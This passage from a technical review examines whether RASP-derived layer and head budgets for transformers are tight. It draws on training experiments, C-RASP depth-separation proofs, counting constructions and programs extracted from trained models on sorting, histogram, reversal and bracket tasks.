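A model of the predicted size that succeeds proves that the size is enough for the accuracy it reached. A smaller model's failure is much weaker evidence that its size is too small, because suitable weights may exist that training didn't find in four attempts.

The table has a case where this is certain. Histograms without BOS have a budget of (1, 2), and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 91.9% with one head. That looks like evidence for the second head, but a one-head program exists for any fixed alphabet:

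```
share(t) = aggregate(select_all, tokens == t)     one for each letter t
inv_len  = aggregate(select_all, indices == 0)
hist     = share(own token) / inv_len
```

All 27 averages use the same selector, so a single head can compute them. On "aab", the share of a's is 2/3 and `inv_len` is 1/3, which gives a count of 2.

The program doesn't need a wide feed-forward layer either. One hidden unit per letter can pick out the right share:

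```
hidden(t) = max(0, share(t) + [token is t] − 1)
```

This equals share(t) for the position's own letter and 0 for every other letter, so adding up the 26 units gives the share that the position needs. The model can then avoid the division. A transformer's last step gives each possible answer a score, and the highest score wins. Let the score for a count of c be:

```
score(c) = 2c · share(own token) − c² · inv_len
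```

For an "a" in "aab", counts of 1, 2 and 3 score 1, 4/3 and 1, so 2 scores highest. In general, the true count has the highest score, and the score is a linear function of two numbers the model already has. One layer with one head and 26 hidden units is therefore enough, leaving aside layer normalisation and rounding, while the models that averaged 91.9% had 512 hidden units.

The double histogram is a second case. A program can compute it with a budget of (2, 1) by dividing the number of equally frequent positions by their frequency, but trained models of that size averaged 73.5% accuracy. The program also fits within their width. Recovering counts of up to 100 takes about 200 hidden units in the first layer, and the same scoring method can replace the division if the second head averages 1/`hist` as well as the BOS marker.

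Averages also don't show the best run, which is the one that matters for capacity. An average of 73.5% over four runs could come from one perfect model and three at about 65%. The 23.1% average for reversal does rule out a perfect run, because a single run at 100% would make the average at least 25%.

In the Dyck-2 row, doubling the two-layer model's heads and vector size lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 94.1%. The larger model could have computed the same function as the smaller one by leaving its extra head and dimensions unused, so the drop in accuracy must be due to training.

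In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained a constrained kind of transformer whose weights convert directly into a Python program. Each head uses one variable as its key and another as its query, and learns which values to match. They knew a solution for reversal with two layers and one head per layer. But models of that size, trained from random initialization on sequences of up to 16 tokens, scored between 23% and 24% in all three runs.

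Friedman and colleagues then set some of the weights by hand, fixed at the values in the known solution at the start of training, and let training find the rest:

| Set at random at the start | Accuracy in three runs |
|---|---|
| everything | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| only the internal feed-forward weights and the final classifier | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| the same, plus what the feed-forward layer reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
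| the same as the second row, plus which values the second head matches | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |

The architecture is the same in every row, so its size can't explain the scores in the first row. Training could fill in the feed-forward layer but mostly failed to find the attention pattern. These constrained models are harder to train than ordinary transformers, so the failure rate doesn't apply to the 2021 experiments, but a low score there could also reflect poor training.

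### Feed-forward width

Weiss and colleagues never varied the number of hidden units, so a one-layer model that fails may need a wider feed-forward layer rather than a second layer.

The double histogram shows how this could happen. One head can collect the share of every letter, and a feed-forward layer can then count how many letters have the same share as the letter at the current position. The obvious method compares each letter with every other, which takes 26 × 25 = 650 comparisons and at least as many hidden units. Models with 512 hidden units might need a method that uses fewer.

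One column of the table also varies the vector size. With one layer fewer, accuracy on the double histogram rose from 40.5% to 83.5% when Weiss and colleagues doubled both the number of heads and the vector size. Because they changed the two together, the result can't separate their effects. Training models of each depth at several vector sizes and feed-forward widths would show how much of each drop in accuracy is due to depth.

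For C-RASP, the counting version of the language, *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives a theoretical width of twice the number of variables in the program plus a constant. This is also an upper bound, since a more compact encoding might let variables share dimensions.

### Later experiments on the same tasks

Friedman and colleagues come closest to repeating the 2021 experiments. They used the same seven tasks and trained ordinary transformers for comparison, but with inputs of at most 16 tokens. They searched over models with two or three layers and four or eight heads per layer. No budget exceeds two heads, so their results can't show whether the budgets are tight. Their best constrained models for reversing and sorting used three layers of eight heads, while the RASP programs need two layers of one head each. The larger sizes reflect which models they searched and how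 well each one trained, and the tasks may need far less.

*Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* seems to contradict the 2021 table on reversal. It reports perfect or near-perfect reversal by models with one layer and one head, whereas Weiss and colleagues' one-layer models averaged 23.1%. Its models had smaller vectors, of 128 dimensions, but trained for 400 epochs.

The later experiment differed from the earlier one in ways that made the task much easier. Its models reversed strings of only two symbols, and each was trained on a narrow range of lengths, either 21 to 30 or 31 to 40. They failed on shorter and longer strings. They also had both an encoder and a decoder. A depth of 1 in such a model normally means one layer in each, so information can pass through an encoder layer before the decoder attends to it. The result shows that a small model can learn to reverse strings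 within a narrow range of lengths, but it doesn't show that a one-layer encoder can reverse a string.

A direct replication would use the original lengths and alphabets, more runs per size, several feed-forward widths and a score for whole sequences. The original training code is in tech-srl's public repository *rasp-exps* (2021).

### What a proof of necessity takes

Ruling out every one-layer model takes a mathematical proof, because no number of failed training runs is enough. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) gives such a proof for transformers that use a causal mask, have no position encodings and round their numbers to a fixed precision, except in the sums inside attention.

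The first step is to reason about programs instead of weights. A C-RASP program counts how many positions so far meet a condition and compares sums of such counts. Its depth is how deeply these counts are nested. Yang and colleagues prove that transformers of depth k in their class, given a BOS token, recognise exactly the languages that C-RASP programs of depth k define. So to show that k layers aren't enough to recognise a language, one only needs to show that no C-RASP program of depth k defines it.

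The output of a depth-1 program depends only on the last symbol and on how often each symbol occurs, not on the order of the others. These transformers therefore can't recognize Dyck-1 with one layer, because "(())" and ")(()" both have two openers and two closers and end in ")", but only the first is balanced. A program of depth 2 can recognize Dyck-1. The proof doesn't cover the encoders trained in 2021, which had position embeddings and could attend in both directions.

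For greater depths, Yang and colleagues use strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's. Take the language of strings with exactly three blocks, such as "aabbba", and suppose that a program of depth 2 recognises it. The argument then runs:

1. Draw each string as a path on a grid that moves right for an "a" and up for a "b". Each point on the path records the counts so far.
2. Each innermost comparison, such as "twice the number of a's is at most three times the number of b's", is true on one side of a straight line. The program has a fixed number of these lines, so a large enough grid contains a rectangle, as large as we like, that none of them crosses.
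3. Fix the start of the string as some a's followed by some b's, chosen so that the path enters the rectangle. Fix the end as a run of a's. In the middle, every innermost comparison keeps the same truth value, so a constant can replace it. On these strings, the program now has depth 1.
4. A program of depth 1 can't detect the order of symbols in the middle. With "ba" in the middle, the string has three blocks. With "ab" it has five. The program must give both the same answer, so it is wrong on one of them.

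Each further level of depth takes another round of steps 2 and 3, which fixes one more block at the start. In general, k + 1 layers can recognise the strings with k + 1 blocks, but k layers can't.

The theorem concerns inputs of every length, but a model may well succeed on all inputs up to some maximum length. Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for several position encodings, using a different set of languages, but they expect only extremely long inputs to reveal the limit in practice. A proof about inputs of up to 100 tokens would have to limit width as well as depth. Yang and colleagues describe one such result, by Chen, Peng and Wu, in which k layers need an impractically large width to apply k + 1 functions in sequence, while k + 1 layers need only a modest one.

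Yang and colleagues also trained transformers to compare with their theorem. At each position, the model had to predict which symbols could come next in a string with a given number of blocks. This is easier than recognising the language, because every input is valid, and the theory predicts that k layers can handle k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. They trained on strings of 201 to 250 symbols, tested on lengths up to 400, and counted a string as correct only if every prediction in it was right:

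| Blocks | Layers needed in theory | Accuracy with that many | Accuracy with one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 22% |
| 6 | 4 | 100% | 37% |
| 8 | 6 | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | 8 | 96% | 77% |
| 12 | 10 | 62% | 27% |

Accuracy drops where the theory predicts, but the scores alone wouldn't be enough to identify the limit. With seven layers, accuracy was 77% on the ten-block strings, although no seven-layer model in the class can handle them at every length. With ten layers, it was only 62% on the twelve-block strings, even though the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist.

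## Which algorithms trained transformers use instead

Most of the models Weiss and colleagues trained in 2021 gave nearly perfect answers without attending to the positions selected by the RASP programs for their tasks. These models must have used other algorithms, or other ways of carrying out the same ones. For several of the tasks, a likely candidate is a smaller program built on a head that attends equally to every position, and so computes the fraction of the input that each symbol makes up. The one-head program for histograms without BOS works this way, and the same head can also be used to sort.

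### Sorting with one uniform head

Counting sort, a simple form of bucket sort, finds how many copies of each symbol a list contains and writes them out in order. In a transformer, each position has to find its own symbol. Take "§bab", and treat § as the first letter of the alphabet. In the sorted output, every letter fills one block, which starts where the blocks of the earlier letters end:

| | § | a | b |
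|---|---|---|---|
| share of the input | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| start of its block | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Each of the four positions takes up a quarter of the output, so their midpoints are at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. These fall in the blocks for §, a, b and b, so the output is "§abb".

The head supplies the shares. The feed-forward layer has to supply the midpoint (i + 1/2)/n, where n is the length of the input including §. Since the share of § is 1/n, one hidden unit per position is enough:

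```
hidden(p) = max(0, share(§) + [index is p] − 1)
midpoint  = Σ_p (p + 1/2) · hidden(p)
```

At position i, only the unit for i is active, and it equals 1/n. The model's last step can then give every letter t a score that is linear in the midpoint and the shares:

```
score(t) = Σ_{u ≤ t} (midpoint − start(u))
```

The sum runs over t and all the letters before it. A term is positive if the block for u starts before the midpoint and negative if it starts after, so the score rises until the correct letter and then falls. At position 1 of the example, the scores for §, a and b are 3/8, 1/2 and 3/8, so "a" has the highest score.

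For 100 symbols and 100 positions, this takes about 100 hidden units, and the 2021 models had 512. A one-hot code for the token, the shares and the position would also fit in the models' 256 dimensions if the position were a point on a circle, like the depth in Yao and colleagues' bracket construction, because that takes only two dimensions. With a one-hot code for the position as well, the total would be 300. Leaving aside layer normalisation and rounding, one layer with one head is enough at this scale, although the published program has a budget of (2, 1). This would explain why the one-layer sorting models did almost as well as the two-layer ones.

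The counting-sort program is less general than the one it replaces. Its width grows with the alphabet and the maximum length. It treats copies of a symbol as interchangeable, so it needs no tie-break but can't sort one sequence by the values of another. The 2021 models may have sorted in some other way. Nearly uniform attention in a one-layer sorting model would be evidence for counting sort.

### Two ways to count

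The evidence on counting is more direct. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, trained one-layer, one-head models on the histogram task and compared them with weights they had worked out by hand. Every input had ten tokens from an alphabet of 32, and the models had no position embeddings.

*Counting in Small Transformers* distinguishes relation-based from inventory-based counting. In relation-based counting, the head compares each token with the others, as `selector_width` does, and the feed-forward layer only has to read off the result. In inventory-based counting, the head can mix all the tokens without comparing them. The feed-forward layer has a hidden unit for every symbol and uses these units to work out how much of the mixture comes from the position's own token.

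The uniform-attention program for histograms is inventory-based. It also works when the input length varies, whereas the construction by Behrens and colleagues assumes a fixed length.

For an alphabet of T symbols, their basic constructions need the following sizes:

| Attention | Method | Vector size | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax, with BOS | relation-based | T | 1 |
| softmax, without BOS | inventory-based | T | T |
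| same fixed weights for every input | inventory-based | T | T |
| no softmax, with or without BOS | relation-based | T | 1 |

A single hidden unit can be enough because the models' last step scores each possible count, as in the one-head histogram program. If each score is a different straight-line function of the hidden unit's value, each count can score highest over its own range of values.

With a softmax, the head can only average, so relation-based counting needs BOS, just as `selector_width` needs a marked position. Without the softmax, the weights don't have to sum to 1, so a component that all the tokens share can grow with the number of matching tokens.

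The trained models mostly followed these conditions. With a softmax and no BOS, they came close to 100% accuracy only when the vector size and the number of hidden units were both above 32. With BOS, they could reach similar accuracy with very few hidden units.

One such model, with two hidden units, reached 99.9%. Its attention to BOS depended on how often the current token occurred, as in the RASP program. But the head gave more weight to tokens that differed from the current one than to copies of it, the reverse of the RASP selector. With exactly ten tokens, this works equally well, because the number of tokens that differ from the current one is ten minus the count. On inputs of varying length, the model would also need the length.

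Behrens and colleagues then tested the feed-forward layers separately by giving them artificial mixtures of token vectors. In the BOS model, the predicted count changed with the amount of BOS in the mixture and didn't depend on which other tokens were present. In two models without BOS, the predicted count depended mainly on the amount of the position's own token. These results are consistent with relation-based counting in the BOS model and inventory-based counting in the other two.

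With a sharp enough softmax, the vectors can have far fewer dimensions than the alphabet has symbols. The paper's formula for the number of dimensions is the base-2 logarithm of T + 1, rounded up, plus 2. That gives eight dimensions for 32 symbols (the paper says seven), which is close to the smallest size at which training succeeded. Using such small vectors requires larger attention logits and more precise arithmetic.

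RASP does not imply that a one-layer, one-head model needs BOS to compute a histogram. The budget of one layer and two heads without BOS is an upper bound from one program, and the uniform-attention program is also a RASP program. Behrens and colleagues take RASP to predict that BOS is needed, and present their constructions as evidence against that prediction.

The 2021 histogram models without BOS were far larger than inventory-based counting requires, yet those with one head averaged only 91.9%. Longer inputs may have made the method harder to learn. When Behrens and colleagues increased the length to 30 tokens without training longer, their models also did worse at sizes that should have been sufficient.

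A model with a BOS token and plenty of hidden units could use either method. Behrens and colleagues looked for signs of each in the feed-forward weights of such models but couldn't tell which method the models had learned, or whether they combined the two.

### Transformers that convert into programs

Each constrained transformer that Friedman and colleagues trained converts exactly into a Python program, so there is no uncertainty about which algorithm it uses. Their best models for sorting and reversing used three layers of eight heads, far more than the RASP programs use, even though the inputs had at most eight tokens, and this difference needs explaining.

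Part of this gap comes from the limited range of sizes in their main search. Half of the heads in each model copied a value from one position, and the other half counted matching positions. When Friedman and colleagues trained models without counting heads, a sorting model with three layers of two heads each reached 99.99%, slightly more than the eight-head model's 99.83%, so sorting short lists in this architecture doesn't take eight heads per layer.

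The constraints also affect which algorithm a model learns, at least for sorting. Each head pairs every query value with exactly one key value, so it can't express "smaller than", which the RASP sorting program relies on. With eight symbols, a model could need seven counting heads to do the same job, one for each possible distance between two symbols. Friedman and colleagues also tried heads that could match several key values. Accuracy was about the same, and the programs were harder to understand.

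Friedman and colleagues partly set by hand a two-layer, one-head solution for reversal that satisfies the constraints, so the constraints can't be the explanation for that task. They conclude that training is the main obstacle in general, since they could write perfect programs for many tasks that their models failed to learn.

The programs that training did find rely heavily on shortcuts:

- A sorting program of about 300 lines has a head that searches for a 1 from positions 1 and 2 and for a 4 from positions 3 to 6. If it finds one, that symbol becomes a more likely output there. Like counting sort, this combines a position with facts about the whole input, but it uses rough evidence instead of exact counts.
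- For the double histogram, part of a program checks whether the current token occurs more than once. If so, it favours an answer of 1 or 2, because an input of eight tokens has little room for several others that are equally frequent.
- Part of a Dyck-2 program checks whether a closer comes directly after an opener of the wrong type, then passes the result on to later positions. By itself, this check would miss the error at the end of "([]]".

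Such shortcuts work poorly for longer inputs. When Friedman and colleagues doubled both the maximum input length and the alphabet size to 16, accuracy fell on most tasks. In the hardest case, the constrained model was more than 50 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary transformer.

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son's *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (2025) and Zhang and colleagues' Discrete Transformer (2026) continue this approach. Huang and colleagues point out that all three projects train modified transformers designed to be readable, so their programs don't show what an ordinary transformer learns.

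### Extracting programs from ordinary transformers

Huang and colleagues used small transformer decoders in the style of GPT-2, with a causal mask and ordinary training. The models had one, two or four layers, with one, two or four heads per layer.

The extraction starts by rewriting the whole model in D-RASP, with a separate variable for every route that information can take through the model. For example, after one layer with one head, the variables are the tokens, the positions, the head's average of each, and the output of the feed-forward layer. The program reproduces the model exactly if the model's layer normalisation acts linearly, but it quickly becomes too long to read as layers are added. A model with one layer of four heads takes 56 lines, and a model with four such layers takes 16,201,616.

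Huang and colleagues then remove unnecessary parts of the model. For each connection, they train a gate that either keeps the connection or replaces its signal with a constant. The training objective penalises every connection that remains and any change in the model's output. They prune whole components before individual routes, so they never have to write out the full program. At the same time, they replace each layer normalisation with a linear approximation.

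Finally, they try to replace the remaining matrices and feed-forward layers with simple operations from a fixed library, such as "key equals query" or "key is one position before the query". When nothing in the library fits, a person has to interpret the operation from plots of its weights or from sample inputs and outputs. In the published programs, the library covered only 34% of the selectors, 30% of the output matrices and 19% of the feed-forward operations.

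An extraction counts as successful if the program and the model agree on at least 90% of inputs. Agreement on an input requires the same answer at every position that counted in training, which makes this measure much stricter than per-token accuracy. It compares the program's answers with the model's rather than with the correct ones, which suits the aim of describing the model. The final replacement step can lower the agreement, and at least two of the published programs fall below the threshold, at 80% and 86%.

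### How often it worked

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. For each task, they kept the model that did best on long inputs. A model passed if it got at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens entirely right:

| | Tasks | Passed on long inputs | Passed and gave a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

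None of the six models that failed on long inputs gave a program.

The link between passing on long inputs and giving a program is strong but not exact. Huang and colleagues also trained ten models from different random starts for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. On copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, all ten models passed on long inputs but only seven gave programs. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none passed but two gave programs.

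A failed extraction doesn't mean the model lacks a simple algorithm. The extraction method worked on models trained on languages with one type of bracket and maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12. It failed on the model for depth 3, even though that model scored 100% on long inputs. That model's layer normalisation had no good linear replacement.

Whether a model passes a test on long inputs also depends on which inputs the test contains. One of the languages consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which only 2s follow the last 0. A one-layer model scored 100% on it, although no C-RASP program can define this language and Huang and colleagues couldn't extract a program from the model. They suggest that their test may have been too easy because it varied the length of the strings but didn't include especially hard ones.

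### The tasks are easier than in 2021

Several of the tasks have the same names as those of Weiss and colleagues, but they require less of the model:

| Task | Weiss and colleagues (2021) | Huang and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | list all distinct tokens by frequency | give only the most frequent token |
| Sort | fill every position at once, repeats allowed | give the next number, no repeats |
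| Reverse | fill every position at once, repeats allowed | give the next token, no repeats |
| Brackets | label every prefix, including illegal ones | list the symbols that may come next in a legal string |

An encoder produces its whole output in one pass, while a decoder runs once for each output token and can use its earlier output as extra memory. For a sorted list of ten numbers, the decoder takes eleven passes, including one for the end marker.

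Huang and colleagues gave the bracket models only legal strings because they had trouble making good illegal ones. Random illegal strings are usually too easy to tell from legal ones. In preliminary experiments, models still learned shortcuts on the bracket languages even when the illegal strings came from a published method for generating harder ones.

### The most frequent token

The program for the most frequent token has three lines. In simplified notation:

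```
shares     = average of the one-hot token vectors
scores     = shares, ignoring the special tokens
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

The separator at the end of the input can attend to every letter despite the causal mask, so a head with uniform attention computes each letter's share there. The model then outputs the letter with the largest share, without needing exact counts or the feed-forward layer.

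Huang and colleagues extracted essentially this program from a one-layer model and a four-layer model, each with four heads per layer. Ten more one-layer models, trained from different random initializations, all yielded the same program, although pruning left seven different sets of connections among them. The size of a trained model can therefore be a poor guide to the size of its algorithm, since a four-layer model may need only one of its layers.

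The 2021 program for listing tokens by frequency also has to put the other tokens in order and give each one its own position, which takes its second and third layers. The result therefore doesn't show that the program's budget of (3, 2) is too large.

### Sorting by finding the next larger number

The extracted sorting program doesn't count anything. Given "10 15 4 9" and a separator, the model should write "4 9 10 15" and then an end marker. At every step, the head attends to the numbers larger than the current one and gives most weight to the smallest of them:

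| Current token | Larger numbers in the input | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| separator | all of them | 4 |
| 4 | 9, 10, 15 | 9 |
| 9 | 10, 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | none | end marker |

The head puts weight on several numbers, so the feed-forward layer narrows the result to the one with the most weight. When no larger number exists, the head's attention is spread out, and the feed-forward layer turns this into an end marker.

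The trained model has one layer with one head and was correct on all the long test inputs. The extracted program agreed with the model on only 90% of inputs after the final step.

Each row of the head's query-key matrix has its highest entry at the next number up, and the entries decrease from there. The trained model therefore ranks keys, as the imagined operator `select_best` would, whereas a standard RASP selector can't.

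This method depends on having the previous output as the current token. An encoder doesn't receive the previous output, so it has to compute a rank to determine which number belongs at each position. The method also requires the numbers to be different. If the list contained two 9s, the model would have to count how many 9s it had already written before moving on to 10.

### Copying and reversal

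Copying a string with no repeated tokens takes two heads, one in each of two layers. The first-layer head copies each token to the position after it. The second-layer head then attends to the position whose previous token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. If the string contains "14 23" and the model has just written 14, the second head attends to the 23 and the model writes it next. Interpretability researchers call this mechanism an induction head, and Huang and colleagues note that other studies have found it in large language models.

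For reversal, the extracted program works in the opposite direction. After writing a token, the model finds it in the input and writes the one before it. A two-layer model with one head per layer learned to do this and got 99.2% of the longest inputs right. The model is the same size as the 2021 reversal budget, (2, 1), but it uses a different algorithm, which matches tokens and, unlike the RASP program, doesn't need the length of the input.

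Models of the same size can also divide a task differently between attention heads and feed-forward layers. Huang and colleagues studied two models, each with two layers of four heads, that copied strings in which tokens could repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens couldn't. One model used only attention heads. In the other, the feed-forward layer combined the current token and the two before it into a single value, with a separate dimension for every possible triple.

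### Brackets with one aggregate

The simplest of the extracted bracket programs is for strings with one type of bracket and a depth of at most 4. It has a single aggregate, a uniform head that collects the shares of BOS, openers and closers. The feed-forward layer then compares them:

```
an opener may come next   if openers − closers < 4 · BOS
a closer may come next    if openers > closers
the string may end        if openers = closers
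```

After "((((", the shares are 1/5 for BOS and 4/5 for openers. The opener share minus the closer share is 4/5, which equals 4 · 1/5, so another opener isn't allowed. The program doesn't need to convert the shares into counts.

Every input is legal, so the balance is never negative, and the model doesn't need the second layer that Weiss and colleagues' program for Dyck-1-PTF uses to check for a negative balance. The extracted program would treat ")(" as balanced, which is the kind of mistake that one-layer C-RASP programs can't avoid on Dyck-1.

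The bracket programs for depths of 2 and 12 are more complicated variants of the same method, in which the heads weight openers and closers differently. These languages each have only one type of bracket, so the results don't show how a trained transformer pairs closers with their openers, the task that takes up most of the 2021 program for Dyck-2.

### Models that work only at the lengths they trained on

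Six of the models that Huang and colleagues trained were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on longer ones. Extracting programs from these models may have failed only because the programs also had to reproduce the models' wrong answers on long inputs, so Huang and colleagues repeated the extraction on short inputs alone.

Three of the six models then passed the 90% threshold. For the other three, agreement stayed close to zero once layer normalisation was linear, even though almost all of the models' own answers at those lengths were correct. These three models therefore don't implement a short program of the kind this method can find.

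Weiss and colleagues tested their models only at the lengths used in training. A model can score above 99% on such a test by using either a short program that also works on longer inputs or a method that fails just beyond the training lengths. The 2021 accuracies are consistent with either.
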